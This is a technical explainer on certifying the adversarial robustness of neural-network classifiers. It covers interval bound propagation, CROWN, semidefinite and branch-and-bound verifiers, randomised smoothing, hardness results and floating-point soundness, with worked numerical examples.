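# Certified adversarial robustness: interval bounds, randomised smoothing and learned input distributions

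## What a robustness certificate states

A classifier is a function that assigns every input one label from a fixed list. An image classifier takes a list of pixel brightness values and returns a label such as "cat" or "stop sign". Most image classifiers are neural networks, which pass the input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants called biases, and usually applies a simple function to each coordinate of the result. The most common such function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces one score per label, and the network predicts the label with the highest score.

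Training adjusts the weights until the network labels most of a set of examples correctly. A network that also does well on new examples can still mislabel them after small changes. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) described inputs, called adversarial examples, that deep networks get wrong although they are indistinguishable from regular examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) defined them as inputs with small but deliberately worst-case changes, and found that networks often mislabel them with high confidence.

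A robustness certificate is a proof, for one classifier and one input, that no input change from a stated set alters the prediction. The prediction itself may still be wrong. Bollig (2026) observes in *Verification of Neural Networks* that specifying exactly which pictures show a dog is so hard that anyone who could do it would probably not need the network. Stability under small changes, however, can be defined exactly.

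### Perturbation sets, radii and certified accuracy

The stated set of altered inputs is called the perturbation set. Most work uses a ball around the original input x. The ℓ2 ball of radius r contains every input within Euclidean distance r of x. The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε contains every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most ε. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets an attacker change every colour value at once, each by up to eight of the 255 steps in its range.

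A certificate establishes that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in B(x), where f(x) is the predicted label and B(x) is the perturbation set. Equivalently, the margin, which is the score of the original class minus the highest other score, stays positive throughout B(x). Most methods for networks therefore compute a lower bound on the margin over B(x) and certify the input when the bound is positive.

In deployment, the defender has only the input that arrived, which an attacker may already have altered. A certificate for this input is still useful. If the attacker moved the original by at most r, the original lies in the ball of radius r around the received input, and a certificate for that ball shows that the classifier gives both the same label. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, point out that this reasoning needs care when the perturbation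 set is not symmetric. If an attacker inserts words into a text, the certificate has to cover deletions, because deleting the inserted words recovers the original.

How large the ball should be depends on the dataset. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, measured how close images of different classes lie to one another. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the closest pair in their sample was 0.88 apart in ℓ∞ distance. In a collection of German traffic signs, the closest pair was 0.07 apart. The image halfway between those two signs lies within 0.035 of both, so no classifier can label both signs correctly and be robust at that radius around each. A radius of 0.3, a common choice for MNIST, would therefore be too large for the traffic signs.

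The certified radius is the radius of the largest ball around an input within which a method proves that the prediction stays constant. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and the method certifies at a given radius. Zargarbashi and colleagues used randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, to certify 70.06% of inputs from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14. The certified accuracy was 56.08%, so the method certified a wrong label for about one image in seven.

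### Attacks bound robustness from above

An attack searches for an adversarial example. The standard one, projected gradient descent, repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that most increases the classifier's error and pulls it back whenever it leaves the ball. If the search succeeds, the true robust radius can be no larger than the perturbation it found. A failed search doesn't prove that there is no adversarial example, because attacks are heuristic and can miss them (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*).

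A certificate errs in the opposite direction. A valid one rules out every attack within the ball, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, but a method can fail to certify an input that is in fact robust. For any one input this gives

certified radius ≤ true robust radius ≤ size of the smallest adversarial perturbation found.

The same ordering holds for a test set. Suppose that, of 100 images, a method certifies 55 with correct labels, and the classifier misclassifies 30 others, either without an attack or under one. True robust accuracy then lies between 55% and 70%. For the remaining 15 images, either the attack was too weak or the certificate was too loose, and one cannot tell which from the two numbers alone. Accuracy under the attacks tried is called empirical robustness, and it is never lower than true robust accuracy.

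Results at a single radius can also mislead. Risse and colleagues attacked several networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. At an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, a network trained on adversarial examples had an error of 38%, against 43% for a network trained to minimise a provable bound on its worst-case loss. At 8/255, the network trained on adversarial examples did worse, with an error of 92% against 73%. Risse and colleagues recommend plotting error against the whole range of radii.

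### An exact case: the linear classifier

For a linear classifier with two classes, the upper and lower bounds are equal. The classifier computes the score s = w·x + b for an input x, where w is a vector of weights and b is a constant, and its prediction depends only on the sign of s. Adding a perturbation δ to x changes the score by w·δ, so the prediction can flip only if |w·δ| is at least |s|.

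For the ℓ2 ball, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of w. Any δ shorter than |s|/‖w‖₂ therefore cannot change the sign of the score s. The bound is exact because δ = −s·w/‖w‖₂² has that length and brings the score to zero. *DeepFool* (2015) describes the robustness of such a classifier as the distance from the input to the separating hyperplane. The smallest perturbation that reaches the hyperplane moves the input to its orthogonal projection.

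For the ℓ∞ ball, each coordinate of δ is at most ε in size, so |w·δ| ≤ ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …) = ε‖w‖₁. The robust radius is therefore |s|/‖w‖₁, and an attacker reaches the boundary by moving every coordinate by that amount in the direction that lowers |s|. Risse and colleagues use Hölder's inequality to prove the general version for all ℓp norms.

For w = (3, −4), b = 1 and x = (2, 0.5), the score is 6 − 2 + 1 = 5. Since ‖w‖₂ = 5 and ‖w‖₁ = 7, the ℓ2 radius is 1 and the ℓ∞ radius is 5/7, or about 0.71. The shortest ℓ2 perturbation that reaches the boundary is (−0.6, 0.8), which gives the input (1.4, 1.3) and the score 4.2 − 5.2 + 1 = 0. The shortest ℓ∞ perturbation is (−5/7, 5/7), which changes the score by −15/7 − 20/7 = −5.

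These radii are close in two dimensions but can differ widely when there are many coordinates. If all 784 weights of a classifier for 28 × 28 images have the same size a, then ‖w‖₂ = 28a but ‖w‖₁ = 784a, and an ℓ2 radius of 2.8 corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. Hundreds of tiny changes add up when they all push the score the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this kind of linear behaviour, rather than nonlinearity or overfitting, is the main cause of adversarial examples in neural networks.

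### Why the exact problem is hard for ReLU networks

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Once we fix which ReLUs are active (positive input) and which are inactive, every layer is a linear map plus a constant. We can then use linear programs, which can be solved efficiently, to check whether any input in an ℓ∞ ball with that pattern flips the prediction. But N ReLUs allow up to 2^N activation patterns.

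A cleverer algorithm almost certainly could not avoid trying the patterns in every case, because the problem is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as all of them. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired gaps in an earlier proof by Guy Katz and colleagues and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

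*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) illustrates the reason with a construction that starts from 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three literals to be true, where a literal is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause.

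Each variable has an input coordinate between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and a negated variable has the value 1 − x. Each clause has four ReLUs. Three compute max(0, value − 1/2), one for each literal, and have output weight 2/3. The fourth computes max(0, average of the three values − 1/3) and has output weight −1. When every input is 0 or 1, the first three ReLUs of a clause with k true literals add k/3 to the output, and the fourth subtracts (k − 1)/3 if k is at least 1. A clause therefore contributes 1/3 if it is satisfied and 0 otherwise. Soltanalian proves that rounding a fractional input to zeros and ones never lowers the output. For m clauses, the maximum over the whole box is therefore (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false.

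That box is an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/2 around the point whose coordinates all equal 1/2. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when the output exceeds m/3 − 1/6 and "no" otherwise. The output at the centre is −m/6, so the classifier answers "no" there, and this answer is robust over the ball exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. A fast method that always decided robustness correctly would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly.

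Soltanalian shows that, under a standard complexity assumption, the worst-case hardness does not depend on perfectly aligned weights, because it persists when small random noise is added to every weight. The theorem does not imply that typical trained networks are hard. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends the hardness to every input region that contains an open set, however small. Low-dimensional inputs help only to a limited extent. A network with ℓ layers of at most n neurons and d inputs can have on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear regions. Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, roughly that 3SAT requires exponential time, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that enumerating these regions is essentially the best possible general algorithm.

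A certification method is sound if it never certifies an input whose classification an allowed perturbation can change. It is complete if it also certifies every robust input. Complete methods split the problem into cases by which ReLUs are active, and can take exponential time. The survey *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) reports that they can handle about 100,000 neurons in networks trained to be easy to certify, and about 10,000 neurons in roughly six layers in other networks. Incomplete methods, such as interval bounds, replace the exact calculation with a lower bound on the margin that takes less computation.

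Incomplete methods give loose bounds. Li and colleagues report that even the tightest relaxation that treats each ReLU separately usually certifies radii 1.5 to 5 times smaller than complete verification does. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an ℓ1 radius within a factor of about ln n of the true one for every network with n neurons. (The ℓ1 distance adds up the sizes of the changes to all coordinates.) An incomplete method's failure to certify a network's robustness is therefore only weak evidence that the network is fragile.

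The soundness proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Li and colleagues cite two teams who found that some complete verifiers are unsound in floating-point arithmetic, and that an adversary can exploit the rounding to fool these verifiers.

### Three kinds of guarantee

A deterministic certificate for one input has no failure probability. If the mathematics and the arithmetic are right, no perturbation in the set changes the prediction. Such certificates come from interval bounds or from proven bounds on a network's Lipschitz constant, which is the most its output can change per unit change of input.

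A probabilistic certificate also concerns one particular input, but the method that issues it relies on random samples. Randomised smoothing depends on how often the classifier returns each label under noise, and it can only estimate those frequencies from a finite number of noisy copies of the input. The user sets a failure probability α in advance, often 0.1%. Li and colleagues define the guarantee to mean that, if the input is not robust, the method has probability at least 1 − α of not certifying it. This probability comes from the method's sampling, not the choice of input, so an attacker cannot raise the failure rate above α by picking a particular image. Over 10,000 inputs with α = 0.1%, the expected number of false certificates is at most ten.

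A marginal guarantee holds only on average over a distribution of inputs. Zargarbashi and colleagues build one by replacing the smoothing certificate with a test that needs far less computation. They tune the test on unlabelled examples so that, over future inputs, the chance that it accepts an input whose prediction an attacker has flipped is at most α. In their ImageNet experiment, with α set to 5%, certification took one run of the network per image instead of 1,950, and the share of accepted inputs fell from 70.06% to 56.11%.

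The saving weakens the guarantee, which requires later clean inputs to be exchangeable with the tuning examples, meaning roughly that they come from the same source. The bound also does not hold separately for each input or class. If one class makes up 5% of the traffic, an attacker could flip every prediction in that class, and the test could approve them all, without violating a 5% guarantee.

### Generative models and the four roles of a learned distribution

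A generative model learns how the inputs themselves are distributed. Fitted to one class at a time, it gives a class-conditional density p(x | y), which measures how likely the input x is among inputs of class y. Bayes' rule converts these densities into class probabilities:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / Σ p(x | y′) p(y′),

where p(y) is the frequency of class y and the sum runs over all classes y′. A generative classifier predicts the class with the highest result.

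We can obtain the linear classifier above by modelling two equally frequent classes as Gaussians with means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same variance σ² in every direction. The logarithm of p(x | 1)/p(x | 0) is then w·x + b, with w = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ² and b = (‖μ₀‖₂² − ‖μ₁‖₂²)/(2σ²), and the ℓ2 robust radius is |w·x + b|/‖w‖₂ as before. This radius is exact even if the real classes look nothing like Gaussians, although a bad fit makes more of the predictions wrong.

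Images need richer models, and their densities are rarely computable. Many such models explain x through hidden variables z, so that p(x) is an integral over every possible z. The usual substitute is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. For any distribution q over the hidden variables,

log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x, z) − log q(z)],

where E_q is the average over z drawn from q. The gap between the two sides is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between q and the model's own distribution of z given x. The gap matters for classification because it can differ between classes. If class A has a log-likelihood of −90 and an ELBO of −100, while class B has −97 and −98, the likelihood favours A and the ELBO favours B.

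A diffusion model is a generative model that learns to remove Gaussian noise from data at many noise levels. It produces new samples by starting from pure noise and denoising in steps. A suitably weighted sum of its denoising errors also yields an evidence lower bound (ELBO) on the log-likelihood, so one network can act as a denoiser, an image generator or an approximate density.

A learned distribution can play four roles in certification. One is only to raise accuracy. *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* (Delattre and Cao, 2025) describes a version of randomised smoothing in which a diffusion model cleans each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. The smoothing proof covers the denoiser and classifier together, so a poor denoiser reduces accuracy and certified radius but cannot make the proof false.

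The distribution may instead define the classifier, as in the Gaussian example. The certificate then applies to the decision rule built from the learned densities, and the proof requires no assumption about the real data.

A robustness guarantee may depend on the input distribution, as in the claim "at most 5% of inputs drawn from p are vulnerable". If p is a learned model and real inputs follow a different distribution, more than 5% of real inputs could be vulnerable even if the claim is true for p.

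Finally, the learned distribution may define which perturbations the certificate covers. A generator turns a short code z into an image, and the perturbation set can consist of all the images it produces from codes near z. This set can include changes of lighting or pose that only a very large ℓ2 ball would contain, but the certificate does not cover a real change of lighting that the generator cannot reproduce.

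## How interval bounds are computed

Interval bound propagation (IBP) uses little compute to find a lower bound on a network's margin over an ℓ∞ ball. It replaces every number in the network's calculation with an interval that must contain it. Each input xᵢ becomes the interval from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε. Each layer turns the intervals for its inputs into intervals for its outputs, and the last layer gives an interval for the margin.

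Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) set out the arithmetic in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. For a linear layer, it is convenient to describe the intervals by a vector of centres μ and a vector of half-widths r, so that neuron i lies between μᵢ − rᵢ and μᵢ + rᵢ. A layer with weights W and biases b then gives

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

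where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. The centre changes as an ordinary input would. The half-widths add up without cancelling, because the lowest value of a neuron combines the low end of every input that has a positive weight with the high end of every input that has a negative weight.

A ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so it maps the interval [l, u] to [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. For example, [−1, 3] becomes [0, 3]. The same rule works for any other increasing function, such as the sigmoid.

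IBP certifies an input if, for every rival class, the lower bound on the predicted class's score minus the rival's score is positive. We could compute this bound by subtracting the rival's upper bound from the predicted class's lower bound, but Gowal and colleagues get a tighter one by merging the subtraction into the last linear layer. Suppose the predicted class's score is 2h₁ − h₂ and the rival's is h₁ + h₂, where the layer's inputs h₁ and h₂ lie in [1.3, 1.7] and [0.3, 0.7]. The scores then have separate intervals of [1.9, 3.1] and [1.6, 2.4], which give a lower bound of 1.9 − 2.4 = −0.5. Merging the subtraction gives h₁ − 2h₂, which is at least 1.3 − 1.4 = −0.1.

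The whole calculation takes about as much compute as two ordinary runs of the network, so it is practical to use the bound as a training loss.

### A robust input that IBP fails to certify

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and margin z:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), z = h₁ − 2h₂.

At x = (1, 0.5), the hidden neurons are 1.5 and 0.5 and the margin is 0.5. In an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, both inputs have half-width ε. Every entry of |W| in the first layer is 1, so both hidden neurons have half-width 2ε. When ε is below 0.25, both ReLUs stay active and leave the intervals unchanged. The last layer has weights 1 and −2, so the margin has half-width 2ε + 2·2ε = 6ε, and the IBP lower bound is 0.5 − 6ε.

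To find the true minimum, note that while both ReLUs are active,

z = (x₁ + x₂) − 2(x₁ − x₂) = −x₁ + 3x₂.

An attacker can lower the margin of 0.5 by at most ε + 3ε, so the true lower bound is 0.5 − 4ε. At ε = 0.1, the margin is at least 0.1, so the input is robust, but interval bound propagation (IBP) gives a lower bound of −0.1 and fails to certify it. The true robust radius is 0.125, while IBP certifies only radii below 0.083.

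The intervals for h₁ and h₂ are exact, but IBP introduces error by combining them as if the two neurons could vary independently. At ε = 0.1, the IBP bound pairs h₁ = 1.3 with h₂ = 0.7, but no input produces both, because the first requires x₁ = 0.9 and the second requires x₁ = 1.1. The reachable pairs form a diamond, and IBP encloses it in a square with twice the area. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) give a simpler example in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, where interval arithmetic bounds x − x by [−1, 1] for x in [0, 1], although the answer is always 0.

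These errors can multiply with depth. Suppose every layer has 100 neurons and each weight is randomly 0.1 or −0.1. Each row of |W| sums to 10, so the IBP half-widths grow tenfold at each linear layer and 100,000-fold over five. Without ReLUs, the five layers would be equivalent to a single matrix. The absolute values in one of its rows would typically sum to only about 8, because most of the products of weights cancel, so the exact half-widths would grow only about eightfold.

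### Linear bounds on unstable ReLUs

A tighter method has to track how the neurons depend on the inputs. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) does this with CROWN, which bounds each neuron by linear functions instead of constants.

CROWN first needs an interval [l, u] for the input y of each ReLU. If l is at least 0, the ReLU is active throughout the ball and equals y. If u is at most 0, it equals 0. Only an unstable ReLU, with l < 0 < u, requires an approximation. Between l and u it lies below the straight line

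u(y − l)/(u − l),

which joins its values at the two ends, and above any line αy with α between 0 and 1.

CROWN then works backwards from the margin, which is a linear function of the last hidden layer. It replaces each ReLU with its lower line if the ReLU's coefficient is positive and with its upper line if the coefficient is negative, which gives a linear function of the previous layer that never exceeds the margin. Repeating this down to the input gives a lower bound of the form c·x′ + d, where x′ is any input in the ball. The minimum of this bound over the ball can be computed exactly, as for the linear classifier. For an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x, it is c·x + d − ε‖c‖₁.

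In the worked example both ReLUs are active, so CROWN recovers −x₁ + 3x₂ and the exact bound 0.5 − 4ε. Its approximation matters at another input, x = (0.3, 0.7), with ε = 0.4. There h₁ lies in [0.2, 1.8] and is active, but x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1.2, 0.4], so the second ReLU is unstable. The margin at the centre is 1, and its true minimum over the ball is 0.2. IBP gives 0.2 − 2·0.4 = −0.6. CROWN uses the upper line h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1.2)/4, which gives

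z ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.6.

The minimum of the right-hand side is −0.2, at (−0.1, 0.3). This is much better than IBP but still does not certify the input.

CROWN takes more computation than IBP because it repeats the backward pass to bound the neurons in each hidden layer. Zhang and colleagues report a running time of about one minute on one processor core for a network with over 10,000 neurons. CROWN's certified radii were up to 26% larger than those of Fast-Lin, an earlier method that gives the upper and lower lines the same slope. A later version, α-CROWN, searches for the values of α that give the tightest final bound. Any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping the search early only makes the bound looser.

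### Semidefinite bounds

CROWN still approximates each ReLU separately. Semidefinite bounds also use relations between pairs of neurons. They start from the fact that h = ReLU(y) is equivalent to three conditions:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ y, and h(h − y) ≤ 0.

The third condition, together with the other two, forces h to equal either 0 or y. The products of neuron values in these conditions make the exact problem hard. The relaxation treats all pairwise products as separate unknowns and arranges them in a matrix. It requires only that the matrix have no negative eigenvalues, a condition that every genuine set of products satisfies. The matrix includes products such as h₁h₂, so the bound can use some of the information that IBP discards.

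The standard algorithms for this problem, interior-point methods, take time proportional to n⁶ and memory proportional to n⁴ for a network of n neurons. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm whose memory use is proportional to n. It attaches a non-negative multiplier to each condition and improves the multipliers step by step. Each step takes a fixed number of forward and backward passes through the network. Any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound, so the algorithm can stop as soon as the bound is good enough.

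The gain was large for networks trained on adversarial examples but not trained to be easier to certify. On MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, linear relaxations certified 1% of test images with correct labels and the semidefinite method certified 88%. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the figures were 6% and 40%. Each comparison used the same networks for both methods, so the low figures for linear relaxations were due to loose bounds rather than fragile networks.

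### Branch and bound

Another remedy is to split the problem. For x = (0.3, 0.7) and ε = 0.4, CROWN failed because the sign of x₁ − x₂ was unknown. We can treat the two signs separately:

- If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then h₂ = 0 and z = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.2 in the ball.
- If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and z = −x₁ + 3x₂, which is also at least 0.2.

Every input in the ball falls under one of the cases, so the input is robust if the bound is positive in each case. This method, called branch and bound, computes a quick bound, stops if it is positive, and otherwise splits on the sign of an unstable ReLU and repeats for each case. Given enough time, the method is complete. In the worst case it has to go through every activation pattern, but a good bound often settles many patterns at once.

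The program αβ-CROWN combines this search with α-CROWN bounds, which it computes on graphics processors. The β is a multiplier that brings each branch's assumption into the bound. If a branch assumes y ≥ 0, then z ≥ z − βy there for any β ≥ 0. A lower bound on z − βy over the whole ball is therefore a lower bound on z in that branch, and the program searches for the β that makes this bound largest.

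αβ-CROWN won the 2026 edition of an annual competition for such programs, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Of the 3,373 problems in the main track, it proved the required property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in 1,182. A deliberately simple entry, which runs an attack and then CROWN and α-CROWN without any splitting, proved 544. Splitting does not explain the whole difference, because the simple entry also ran on a machine without a graphics processor.

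The computing time can still be prohibitive. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of αβ-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, 2,994 of 60,000 checks ran out of time. Timeouts were most common for a wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, which had a certified accuracy of 60.28% and timeouts on 14.33% of the images. A narrower network had a certified accuracy of 66.04% and timeouts on 6.58%. If every image that timed out were robust, the wide network would reach 74.61% and the narrower one 72.62%, so the test does not settle which network is more robust.

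### What intervals can prove in principle

IBP is very loose on arbitrary networks, and choosing the weights well cannot always make it exact. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves this for a problem with three points on a line, where −2 and 2 belong to one class and 0 belongs to the other. The sign of 1 − |x| classifies all three points robustly at every radius below 1, and a ReLU network can compute 1 − |x| as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). But no ReLU network, whatever its depth or connections, allows IBP to prove robustness at all of these radii.

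The proof starts from the fact that such a network must change sign exactly at −1 and 1, so its output is 0 at both points. Mirman and colleagues show that if a ReLU network has the same output at two points, some interval strictly between them has IBP bounds that include that output. Some interval [a, b] with −1 < a ≤ b < 1 therefore has bounds that include 0. Some ball around 0 with a radius below 1 contains [a, b], and enlarging an interval never tightens its bounds, so the bounds for that ball also include 0. IBP therefore cannot certify the ball, although the network is robust there.

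The theorem leaves room for networks that come arbitrarily close. For 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the IBP lower bound around 0 is 1 − 2ε, which certifies radii below 0.5. The network

1 − 10·ReLU(x − 0.9) − 10·ReLU(−x − 0.9)

changes sign at the same places but stays flat until 0.9. IBP certifies it up to 0.95 around 0, and at every radius below 1 around the other two points. A longer flat section and a steeper drop would bring the certified radius still closer to 1.

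Mirman and colleagues present their result as an explanation for the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy on image datasets. The three-point theorem supports this only weakly, because it applies only to radii arbitrarily close to half the distance between classes. In the MNIST sample that Risse and colleagues measured, half the smallest distance between classes was 0.44, well above the usual test radius of 0.3.

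A second theorem by Mirman and colleagues applies at smaller radii, but only to networks with one hidden layer. It concerns points spaced 2 apart whose classes alternate, and networks that output exactly 1 or −1 at these points. For any radius α up to 1, IBP cannot prove robustness at that radius once there are at least 2/α + 5 points, rounded up. For α = 0.5, nine points are enough. Once a ReLU switches on, it stays on for all inputs further in that direction, so neurons that switch on further along have to cancel the slopes of earlier ones. Interval arithmetic adds the sizes of these slopes instead of cancelling them.

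Deeper networks can avoid this problem. Baader and colleagues had already proved that, for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region and any error δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose lower and upper IBP bounds on every box in the region are within δ of f's true minimum and maximum on that box. Their construction cuts f into thin horizontal slices and builds each slice from small bumps on a grid. It clips the output for each slice so that the interval error cannot exceed the slice's height, and ensures that only four slices can contribute to the error for any one box.

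The two sets of results are compatible. For a fixed radius below 1 in the three-point problem, a robust function has a minimum margin, and IBP can certify a network that approximates the function with an error δ smaller than that margin. But as the radius approaches 1, the margin of a continuous function shrinks to zero, so no single δ works for every radius.

In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) extended the existence theorem to sigmoid, tanh and most other common activation functions, but the size of their construction grows exponentially. They also showed that no efficient general construction exists, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. If we could quickly convert any network into a copy with accurate interval bounds, a single IBP run on the copy would give the range of the original's outputs. Wang and colleagues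 proved that estimating this range is harder than any NP-complete problem, even for outputs between 0 and 1 and any allowed error below 1/2. Starting from a robust network therefore does not make it easy to build one that IBP can certify.

These theorems assume exact real numbers, but computers normally store networks using floating-point numbers, which have finite precision. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any function with inputs between −1 and 1, some floating-point network has interval bounds that exactly match the range of the rounded function on every box. The error δ disappears because there are only finitely many floating-point inputs, and hence finitely many boxes to match. Every robust floating-point classifier therefore has a counterpart that makes the same predictions and that IBP can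 certify. The impossibility result for three points does not carry over to floating-point networks, but the new theorem does not show that training would find these certifiable networks.

### What must be true for the certificate to hold

An IBP certificate applies only to the exact weights used to compute it. Further training or rounding the weights to save memory produces a different network, which needs its own certificate. The calculation must also include any preprocessing. If the software divides pixel values by 0.25 before the first layer, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03 in the original image becomes 0.12 at the network's input.

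The starting box must contain the whole perturbation set. IBP can certify an ℓ2 ball of radius r by starting from the ℓ∞ ball of the same radius, which contains it but is much larger. For a 28 × 28 image, the corners of that box lie at an ℓ2 distance of 28r from the centre. CROWN can avoid this problem by minimising its final linear function directly over the ℓ2 ball. The box can also describe something other than pixels, such as a range of codes for an image generator.

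The proof holds for any input, including a blurred photograph, random noise or an image from a source not represented in the training data. The data affect only how often the method succeeds and how often the certified label is correct.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but the program that computes the bounds and the network itself both use floating-point arithmetic, which is inexact.

### Rounding errors

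The result of a floating-point sum can depend on the order of the additions. In the common 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 has no exact representation, so computing 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

A verifier that ignores rounding can report a tiny positive margin when the true bound is negative. Interval methods usually address this with outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that intervals computed this way always contain the exact real-number result of a sum. Verifiers that use numerical optimisation are also vulnerable to errors in the optimiser. An earlier attack designed to exploit these errors misled three such verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested.

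Outward rounding keeps a proof about the ideal network valid, but people use a floating-point version whose outputs may differ. The order in which that version adds numbers depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once. *TAO* (2025), which describes a system for checking neural-network computations, notes that the order can also vary with how the hardware schedules the work. Szász and colleagues prove that an outward-rounded interval computed for one order can exclude the result of another. A verifier that is sound for the ideal network can therefore be unsound for the version in use.

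They demonstrated this with MNIST networks with hidden components that react to numerical precision or to the order of additions. One network had an accuracy of 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another switched between the same two accuracies when the batch size changed from one image to ten, on the same graphics processor and library. All ten verifier configurations they tested, including several versions of β-CROWN, missed the dependence on precision. These networks were deliberately built to behave this way. In an ordinary network, rounding usually changes the scores very little, so certificates with a margin close to zero are most at risk.

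One fix is for the deployed network to always use the same precision, rounding rule and order of additions, and for the verifier to follow them exactly. Interval bounds are then sound for the deployed network too, but software that guarantees a fixed order is slower. Without a fixed order, the verifier would have to find the order that gives the most extreme result, which Szász and colleagues conjecture is NP-hard.

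A looser alternative is to widen each interval by the largest possible rounding error. Barring overflow and underflow, the computed sum of n products wᵢxᵢ differs from the exact sum by at most about n·u·Σ|wᵢxᵢ|, regardless of the order of addition, where u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. For 1,000 products whose absolute values sum to 100, the error is at most about 0.006. Widening the interval by this amount hardly affects a margin of 0.5 but rules out a certificate with a margin of 0.001. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which spaces the representable numbers evenly and so makes rounding errors easier to bound.

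Some current tools account for rounding. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, state that it is sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses rounding in certificates that use Lipschitz constants.

The competition also changed its rules for counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples slightly outside the permitted inputs, so one program could prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. According to Ladner and colleagues, a counterexample must now lie exactly within the permitted inputs. The organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment and accept it over another program's proof only if the output violates the property without any tolerance. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend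 on the chosen environment, and they hope eventually to require each program to produce a proof that others can check.

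## Training networks for interval bounds

IBP certifies almost nothing on an ordinarily trained network, because the ordinary training loss depends only on the network's outputs and not on how it computes them. Suppose two hidden neurons h₁ and h₂ both equal ReLU(x + 2) and the margin is 5h₁ − 4h₂. Near x = 1 the margin is x + 2, so changing x by ε changes the margin by ε. IBP ignores the cancellation between the two neurons and gives a half-width of 5ε + 4ε = 9ε. Output weights of 0.5 and 0.5 would produce the same margin with a half-width of ε. An ordinary training loss has the same value for both networks, but a loss that includes the interval bound is lower for the second.

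Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, measured this looseness in small text classifiers as the ratio of the loss of margin computed by IBP under small perturbations to the true first-order loss of margin. The ratio was between 508 and 178,000 after ordinary training, and about 2 or less after training with interval bounds.

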